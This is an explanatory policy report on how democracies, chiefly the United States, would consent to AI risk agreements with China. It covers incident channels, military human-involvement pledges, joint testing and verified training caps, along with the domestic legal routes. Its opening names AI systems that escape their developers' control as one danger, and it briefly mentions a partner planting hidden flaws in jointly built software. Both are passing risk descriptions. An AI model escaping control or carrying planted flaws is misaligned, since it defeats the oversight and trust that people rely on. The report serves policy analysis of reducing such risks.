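# Democratic consent to AI risk agreements with authoritarian rivals

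## What would a democracy have to consent to?

An AI risk agreement is an understanding between states, legally binding or not, to reduce dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers range from AI systems that help a terrorist build a weapon or give a general false intelligence to systems that escape their developers' control. No country can deal with all of them alone, and the two that build the most capable systems, the United States and China, are rivals. Their leaders met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026 and announced a dialogue on AI, a channel for AI incidents and a pledge about human involvement in military decisions.

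A government that answers to voters needs domestic legal powers and a budget to keep such promises, and its legislature may have to vote. Private companies own most of the relevant chips and models, so some agreements would not work without their cooperation. China's leaders also have to manage domestic politics, but no opposition party there can vote down an agreement or win office by promising to leave it.

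How much consent a democracy needs depends on what it promises. A hotline between two capitals and a ban on large AI projects are both AI risk agreements, but no legislature would treat them alike.

### Four model agreements

Four simplified models cover most of what governments and researchers have proposed. A real agreement could combine them.

| Model | What the governments promise | Officials and money | Changes in law | Access to companies |
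|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Incident channel | To tell each other about serious AI incidents | A duty desk and a secure line; a small budget | Probably none, unless companies must report incidents | Incident reports, if the channel covers private systems |
| B. Human-involvement pledge | To keep people involved in major military decisions | Time of military planners and lawyers | None; a president can order it | None, apart from terms in military contracts |
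| C. Joint safety testing | To test AI systems together and exchange technical information | Scarce technical staff, over years | Possibly export licences or exemptions | Companies' testing methods, perhaps their models |
| D. Verified training cap | To forbid AI training above a set size and let inspectors check | An inspectorate and a registry of chips | A new statute with duties and penalties | Lasting physical access to private data centres |

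The case for Model A rests on time pressure. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network might give either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. A milder incident had already happened that spring. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst's chatbot had mistaken its cargo for nuclear weapons components. Aircraft were in the air before a closer review caught the error. A channel would have helped only if Washington had been willing to ask Beijing about the cargo, or to admit the error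 afterwards. Setting up the desk and the phone line is easy, but a democracy would also have to make the harder choice of which failures to disclose to a rival. The channel announced in September 2026 leaves that choice open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, and the Chinese account in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) is no more specific.

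A democracy would appear to give up even less under Model B. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes and no autonomous AI in "major military actions". How much a democracy would give up depends on terms that nobody has defined. For example, an officer is involved whether they study each AI-selected target or approve two hundred with one click. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

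One precedent is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two sides negotiated when and where to announce it, but neither made its own restraint conditional on the other's. If they are right, a pledge like this requires a democracy to give up little that it wanted to keep. It also gives voters no way to check what they got in return.

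For Model C, MacCarthy and Schonander would start modestly, with each side describing how it tests AI models before release, attacks them on purpose to find weaknesses, and limits the damage, with no concessions traded. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, would call that coordination. They call joint testing collaboration, meaning shared work towards a shared goal, and it carries more risk. Safety research can make AI more capable in general, or help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead. It can also expose secrets, since testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon draws on sensitive knowledge about such weapons. A partner could also plant a hidden flaw in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols may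 suit rivals best. They note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons information.

Domestic support for Model C therefore depends largely on what the two sides exchange. A legislator might accept an exchange about how to run a test but refuse one about what the test found. The choice of delegates also matters. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talk drifted to politics and trade. Access to the models themselves would be harder still to win. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic, three days after the company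 had released one of them to the public. The government later lifted the restriction on that model, Claude Fable 5, but in July it still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved US users. A joint test of a model like Mythos 5 would require the government to reverse its policy and the company to agree.

Model D would require a much larger commitment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft text. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the estimates the paper uses, two models public in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the permitted maximum. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than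 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organisations besides the giant firms. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and the parties would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse.

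*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a look at a suspect site. The paper covers only technical feasibility and sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions that a parliament would argue about. It finds that satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, so the lower an agreement's cap, the more ordinary-looking buildings a democracy would have to let inspectors enter.

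In the United States, compulsory entry by inspectors is subject to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and their property against unreasonable searches. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the amendment constrains only the government, so a company inviting inspectors in raises a different legal question from Congress compelling it to admit them. Congress would have to pass a law to compel entry, and Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent.

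In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that such agreements could work. They argue that monitoring would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which the owners would almost certainly refuse to give. They also fear that limits on AI would become limits on speech protected by the First Amendment. They favour dialogue and reject binding constraints.

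The access objection has a partial answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check how chips are used that excludes personal computers, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends protecting trade secrets by inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps just a few randomly chosen racks. But Scher and colleagues would station people beside the chips at first, because tamper-resistant monitoring devices need more development. Until those devices are ready, McBride and Thierer have the stronger argument about access.

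### Seven points of consent

A democracy can give or refuse consent to an agreement at seven points: when it opens talks, signs, approves, funds, changes its laws, renews and leaves. Different people decide at each point. A president can put Model B in place by opening talks and signing it, while Model D would need consent at all seven.

A democracy can refuse an agreement while it is still being negotiated or after its negotiators have accepted it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), an article by the political scientist Robert Putnam that still shapes discussion of the subject, gives several cases. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as the public learned of them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the "American Selling Price",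 but Congress failed to approve the change.

A legislature can also limit a signed agreement by leaving it in place but refusing to fund the staff needed to run it. Who decides must be settled again when the agreement comes up for renewal or the country considers leaving, and the person with the power to withdraw may not be the one who had the power to join.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. Labour unions can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate with it, just as a lost vote would. The owners of data centres would hold a similar position under Model D, because they could fight inspections in court or move their chips abroad.

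### Lawful, legitimate, lasting

Debates about these agreements often treat three questions as one. Legality concerns whether the person who made a commitment had the constitutional and statutory power to make it. Legitimacy concerns whether that person had the right to commit the people to it. Durability is the factual question of how long the agreement stays in force and the parties keep it, especially after a change of government.

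The answers can differ for the same agreement. A president may issue the Model B pledge lawfully, but that legal power does not settle whether one officeholder has the right to limit what a country can do in war. The pledge might also last for years without any vote, if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each side restrains itself for its own reasons. Conversely, sixty-seven senators could approve Model D after a long public debate, and a court could still find its inspections unconstitutional.

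A popular agreement can still fail to be ratified. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty in 1919, provided the Senate could attach certain reservations. Britain and France would have accepted the reservations, but President Wilson refused, and the treaty failed.

### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam pictures a leader who negotiates at two tables at once. The foreign government sits at the international table (Level I). Legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic table (Level II). An agreement needs approval at both tables in identical wording, since any amendment at home reopens the talks abroad. Each side's win-set is all the possible agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

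An invented example shows why the voting rule matters. Suppose the United States and a rival are negotiating Model D, and the only open issue is how strict inspections should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The rival will accept anything up to 4. Americans fear cheating, so each has a minimum and would accept anything stricter. The president's minimum is 1. If the hundred senators are ranked from least to most demanding, the 51st has a minimum of 3 and the 67th a minimum of 5.

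| Whose agreement the deal needs | Lowest acceptable strictness | Levels the rival also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| The president and 51 senators | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| The president and 67 senators | 5 | None |

A deal is possible under a simple majority but not under the two-thirds rule, even though no one has changed their mind about AI or the rival. (The example leaves out the House of Representatives, which must approve some kinds of US agreement.) If the president signed at 3 anyway and sent the text to the Senate as a treaty, it would fail. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a negotiator means to keep a promise but cannot get the votes.

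Win-sets can change. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. If a similar favour brought the 67th senator down to 4, a treaty would be possible at exactly 4. Better verification technology might instead bring the rival up to 5. Pressure from abroad sometimes helps a government persuade its own people, but Putnam expects it to backfire more often when it comes from an adversary. This suggests that Chinese appeals to the American public could backfire.

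The assumption that stricter terms are always better for Americans is doubtful for data centres, because American companies would be inspected too. A senator worried about trade secrets might reject level 7, and one worried about cheating might reject level 3. Stricter terms would then gain some votes and lose others.

A hard constraint at home can also help a negotiator, because someone who plainly cannot concede more is hard to push. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and Putnam builds on it. In the example, suppose the two sides split the difference between the remaining limits. If the president decides alone, they settle at 2.5. If 51 senators must agree, they settle at 3.5, and the United States gets stricter inspections because its president has less freedom. American negotiators used this tactic with Panama, warning that the canal treaty would have to satisfy 67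 senators. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors argue that the European Union's institutions give it a similar advantage in trade talks with Washington. Putnam adds that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot plead domestic pressure as convincingly.

The advantage disappears when the constraint rules out any deal the other side can accept, as it does at 67 votes. The advantage also depends on the rival believing the constraint is real, and governments often badly misjudge each other's politics. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) found that when both negotiators face constraints at home and information is incomplete, the result can be the opposite of what Schelling's argument predicts.

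Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, is more favourable to Schelling. His model shows that the need for approval helps negotiators in all but extreme cases, but it assumes that everyone, including those who must approve, prefers any deal to none. Americans disagree about whether this holds for AI. McBride and Thierer think the United States does well without a binding agreement, while Scher and colleagues think the absence of one could end in human extinction. The less harmful "no agreement" looks to the people who must approve a deal, the smaller the win-set, and a senator who thinks America is winning the race has little reason to come down from 5.

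## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI, and how was it received at home?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments took six joint steps on AI. Neither appears to have published a signed AI agreement from any of them. The record consists of readouts (summaries that each government wrote for its own public), a White House fact sheet, and officials' remarks at briefings and on television.

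| Step | Outcome | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Plan for official talks on AI risk | White House readout |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks | Separate readouts, no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' readouts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new dialogue between the governments | Chinese foreign ministry briefing |
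| Washington, September 2026 | A date for the next exchange, and an incident channel | White House fact sheet and a near-identical Chinese statement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | A television interview with the US Treasury Secretary |

### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside on 15 November 2023. The White House wrote in its readout that they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. The agreement required each side only to attend a meeting.

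The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. A regional department of the foreign ministry led for China, supported by the science ministry, the planning and industry agencies and the internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the outcomes as modest.

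In Lima, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their readouts. The sentence does not mention AI, but the next one in the White House version calls for prudent and responsible development of military AI. Neither government defined human control or set up a way to verify it. The promise repeated existing US policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" when a president decides to use nuclear weapons. Washington gained China's public acceptance of the same principle.

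Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva talks nor the State Department post behind them survived the change of administration in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to resume the dialogue and found the team uninterested and "far more laissez-faire". No law required the new president to continue the talks, so he could end them without anyone's approval.

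### The talks resume

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's new model Mythos had alarmed both capitals, and officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing that May. Asked about AI at the daily press briefing on 19 May, after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had by then gone more than two years without official talks.

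Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters he expected it to settle at most basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The session took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of consultations on the economy and trade. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the weekend's meeting "very successful".

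Putting the Treasury in charge affects consent at home because a Treasury secretary answers mostly to the Senate's Finance and Banking committees, while the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees would normally examine a hotline or a promise about weapons. Having the Treasury lead also puts AI alongside tariffs and farm purchases, so one side could trade a concession on safety for one on soybeans. There is no evidence that this has happened.

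The leaders' remarks gave little sign that an agreement was coming. On 24 September, the main day of the summit, Trump wrote that "super intelligence" (SI), his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's opening remarks that day instead emphasized a shared responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

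Late the next evening the White House published its fact sheet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares its wording with that of the Chinese government's statement, published the following day. In the American text, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with another exchange due "by November 2026". They also promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost the same, except that it puts the next exchange "in" November and refers throughout to AI rather than SI.

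That second difference is odd, because the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reports. Beijing kept calling it AI, both that weekend and in November. The name makes no practical difference, but the two governments could also publish different accounts of what they had agreed on a harder question, such as what counts as an incident, and neither would have a shared document to point to.

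At the same summit, both sides agreed to set up a second channel by signing a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The article, an Associated Press report, describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on detail. If an AI system misidentifies a warship, this military line may be more useful than the AI channel, since the people who answer it would be closer to the ships.

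In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries also to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest start on joint safety testing (Model C), which the September wording on AI does not mention. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the summit as the promised November exchange. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session.

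### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and he ranked it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. They contain three versions of the promise:

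- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions would restrict a navy differently. Some warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Bessent's first version would require a human to take part in the decision to fire. The second and third would allow the gun to fire automatically, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The third would also allow a system to choose targets for the rest of an operation once an officer had approved the start. Bessent gave all three versions in a single interview, so a senator who asked the administration what the United States had promised could get three different answers.

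No known text settles the matter. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) publicised a Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen, but the administration seems to have issued no counterpart to the September fact sheet. Trump's other comments did not settle it either. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

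China's published account contains no military pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the "safety risks" of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is a recommendation about AI in general, and Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone. A longer version, released less than an hour later, does not mention weapons either. It changes "safety risks" to "security risks" (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both) and adds that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

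Beijing has not contradicted Bessent, as far as is known, and a readout never covers a whole conversation. The omission still makes the 2026 promise weaker than the 2024 one from Lima, because an American official reminding Beijing of it would have to quote the US Treasury Secretary instead of China's own readout.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. It reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's main subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Military AI is not on the list, although a declaration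 about nuclear war would have been a natural place for it.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there.

### Reception outside government

Analysts mostly welcomed the steps but expected little from them. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI incidents would be an important starting point. In the same report, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that Beijing doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. After the summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global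 competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, expected more from the working-level and military contacts, which he thought could make the new stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship.

The AI companies had reasons to favour a channel. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would slow development as a precaution, while warning that Chinese firms might pull ahead. Sam Altman also slowed work at OpenAI. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns and emerging threats. Altman and several other AI executives attended the state dinner for Xi.

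Nothing announced so far has placed a burden on these companies. They don't have to report incidents to the channel or let Chinese officials inspect their models. The package consists of a dialogue, a phone line and a spoken promise, and critics of AI treaties would object to little in it. Even McBride and Thierer, who reject binding limits on AI, favour dialogue.

### What Congress did

None of the six steps needed a vote, and there is no sign that either president asked for one. The Associated Press and Reuters reports on the September and November announcements mention no congressional hearing, letter or resolution in response. Summit reports rarely cover committee business, so this is weak evidence about what individual members said, but it does suggest that Congress's reaction was too small to be included in the coverage.

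Congress had taken up human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi addressed it in their Lima statement. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act with support from Representative Ken Buck, a Republican. The bill, which never became law, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or pick targets for one, without meaningful human control. In December 2024, a month after Lima, Congress passed a weaker provision in the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon.

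| | Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Lima statement, 2024 | Defence act for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Members of both parties | Two presidents | Both houses and the president |
| What it protects | Human control over launch and targeting | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear safeguards, including checks on orders and human action to carry them out |
| Force in the US | A ban on spending, had it passed | Political promise | Statement of policy in a statute |
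| Applies to China | No | Yes, as a political promise | No |

The Lima statement is about the president's decision, whereas the defence act states that AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or the principle that people must act to carry it out. A forged launch order would therefore fall more clearly under the act. But the act's provision is a statement of policy, which carries no penalty and is much weaker than the spending ban that Markey and Lieu wanted.

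The act passed by 281 votes to 140 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. Members were voting on the whole defence budget framework, so these totals are almost no evidence of support for this clause. Still, the clause could hardly have become law against determined opposition. It also gave the American half of the Lima promise a basis in statute without requiring any member to endorse a deal with Beijing, and the American policy would stand even if China broke its word.

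### How to read the silence

Lawmakers may have said little about the six steps because they agreed with them, did not care, or thought the commitments too slight to oppose.

There is some evidence of agreement in Washington on nuclear weapons. A bipartisan bill and a statute support human control, and no organised group there argues for letting a machine make the launch decision. That evidence does not show agreement on the Shenzhen understanding, which also covers conventional forces. Members of Congress who want a human to decide on nuclear war may also want American drones to fire without human approval.

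Congress may have been indifferent to the Geneva talks, but it is hard to believe it was indifferent to China. In March 2024, two months before the talks, the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a U.S. ban, and the measure became law in April. Congress did not pass a law to restore the Geneva channel when it lapsed.

The commitments drew little reaction mostly because they were so slight. None of the announcements required Congress to provide money or change the law, or gave companies a reason to lobby. In Putnam's terms, they needed so little approval at home that almost any version would have fallen inside the American win-set. Members of Congress also had little to examine, since a committee cannot easily question the wording of a promise that exists in three versions and was never put in a document. A US statute requires presidents to report some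 non-binding commitments to Congress, but it is unclear how that would work for a spoken one. The September announcement also came less than six weeks before the midterm elections, which made a reaction even less likely.

If this reading is right, the quiet in Congress cannot count as consent to anything larger than a phone line. Members would probably start to object if the incident channel required American companies to report their failures, or if Bessent's exchange of testing methods conflicted with the export controls that limit what Americans may share with China.

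## Which legal routes can a US president use, and who must agree?

A US president can make a promise to another country by four legal routes. The hardest requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The easiest requires no consent from outside the executive branch, and presidents appear to have used it for all six steps with Beijing.

| Route | Who must agree | Source of authority | Effect in US courts | How common |
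|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators present | The Constitution's Treaty Clause | Some treaties work like statutes; others need a statute first | Under a tenth of binding agreements |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses, before or after the talks | An act of Congress | Courts apply the statute behind it | Probably the most common binding form |
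| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president's own constitutional powers | Courts have enforced a few, mostly settlements of financial claims | Less common, but routine in defence |
| Non-binding instrument | The president or an agency | The president's power to conduct diplomacy, as the executive sees it | None | Over a quarter of the commitments in reports to Congress, 2023–25 |

Presidents can also make an agreement that an existing treaty authorises, but the United States has no AI treaty with China that could serve.

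### Article II treaties

The executive branch negotiates and signs the text, and the president sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee examines it. The full Senate then votes on a resolution of ratification, often without going through the treaty itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* explains. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can defeat the resolution. If it passes, the president may ratify the treaty, which normally takes effect when the governments exchange their ratification papers.

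Senators can also attach conditions to a treaty. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that a president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Some conditions only clarify a phrase, but others change US obligations and so also need the other country's agreement.

Presidents often avoid asking the Senate to approve treaties because they expect to lose. In January 2012 Ellen Tauscher, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said the Obama administration would never make a planned code of conduct for space legally binding, because "I can't get anything ratified". *More Limits on U.S. Space Systems Unacceptable* (Spring and Dodge, 2012) quotes the remark as evidence that the administration was dodging the Senate. Tauscher was exaggerating, since the Senate had approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia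 thirteen months earlier, but the 71 to 26 vote was only six votes more than the treaty needed.

Even a ratified treaty may not be enforceable in US courts. The leading case concerns José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation but held that Texas courts did not have to carry it out. Under the United Nations Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read those words as a promise that governments and legislatures would act later, rather than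 as an order to judges. Congress had passed no statute to carry out the promise, and the president could not do so alone, so Texas went ahead with Medellín's execution that August.

A treaty provision is self-executing if courts can apply it without Congress passing a further statute. This depends on the provision's wording and on what the Senate declared when it consented. Some subjects seem to need a statute whatever the wording. Mulligan cites lower-court decisions holding that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, create crimes or raise taxes, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress.

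A treaty that requires funding or new domestic law also depends on the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties themselves. In 1796, House members argued over whether they had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain. Alexander Hamilton thought they were obliged to, while James Madison thought they could refuse. The House approved the money but reserved the right to refuse in future. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), the question has never been settled, though Congress has usually provided the money. A treaty that capped AI training could therefore bind the United States towards China while leaving American companies free to ignore the cap until both houses passed a law to implement it.

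### Congressional-executive agreements

Both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majority in a bill that the president then signs, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993. Unless Congress has set up a faster procedure in advance, the bill usually needs 60 senators in practice, because it takes that many to end debate. That is seven fewer than a treaty needs in a full Senate, but the House must also agree.

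Congress can also approve agreements before talks begin. A 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, authorises agreements with certain foreign governments on sharing electronic data. Advance approval dates from 1792, when Congress let the postmaster general arrange the exchange of mail with other countries. Such a law can remain in use for decades, so the members who voted for it may never have imagined the agreements later made under it. Congress appears to have passed no such law for AI.

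The State Department cites statutes more often than any other authority for its executive agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Some of these statutes expressly allow international agreements and some do not, and the department seldom explains how it interprets those that do not. An administration could likewise cite a general law on scientific cooperation as authority for an AI agreement.

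Scholars disagree, as Mulligan explains, about whether this route can always replace a treaty. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove regard it as a complete alternative, while John Yoo argues that arms control and political alliances still require a treaty. The Supreme Court has never decided the issue. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question that judges could not answer. The Justice Department has concluded in a legal opinion that Congress can authorise the president to change American obligations substantially, even under an arms control treaty.

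Because no judge decides which form an agreement must take, the choice depends on internal guidelines and political pressure. The State Department weighs eight factors, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation and the preference of Congress. Political pressure can outweigh the other factors, as it did in 1990, when the department was leaning towards an executive agreement for the settlement that ended the wartime allies' rights in Germany. The Senate's majority leader and the chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee both insisted on a treaty. President George H. W. Bush submitted one, and the Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0.

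### Sole executive agreements

A president can bind the country alone on matters within the office's own powers, such as recognising a foreign government or commanding the armed forces. The limits of this power are unclear. According to Mulligan, if the Constitution plainly gives a subject to the president, courts may uphold the agreement even against the wishes of Congress. If the subject is doubtful, they consider how Congress has acted. Silence from Congress strengthens the president's case, while opposition may invalidate the agreement.

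These agreements can affect private companies. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld the deal that freed American hostages in Iran, even though the deal moved American companies' claims against Iran out of US courts and into an international tribunal. The justices relied on a long history of presidents settling such claims without objection from Congress. In *Medellín* the Court suggested that this reasoning might apply only where such a history existed, and presidents have no comparable history of regulating computing.

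The State Department relies on the president's constitutional powers alone for some major commitments, including a security agreement with Ukraine. The most useful precedent for AI is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It required each country to warn the other of certain incidents. The Nixon administration treated it as an executive agreement and did not seek the Senate's consent.

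### Non-binding instruments

A non-binding instrument needs no vote because it creates no legal duty. It may still carry great political weight, as the Helsinki Accords did after 35 countries signed them in 1975. Existing law still applies, so signing one gives an official no new power over companies or money. Either side can abandon it without breaking international law.

Congress has long suspected that presidents use political promises to get around it. In 1969 the Senate passed a resolution stating that only the president and Congress together could make a "national commitment" to help another country with armed force. The resolution had no legal effect, and similar bills later failed. The executive branch still claims that its authority over diplomacy includes making political promises, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on that claim.

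*GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) counts 88 non-binding instruments among the 311 commitments that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. The true share is probably higher, because Congress does not require reports on non-binding defence and intelligence instruments.

### When do limits on weapons need Congress?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, whose current text is in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, restricts the president's choice of route for arms control. It forbids action under this law "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through an Article II treaty or with further legislation by Congress. President Nixon took the legislative route in 1972 for the SALT I interim agreement on nuclear missiles,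 which both houses approved by joint resolution.

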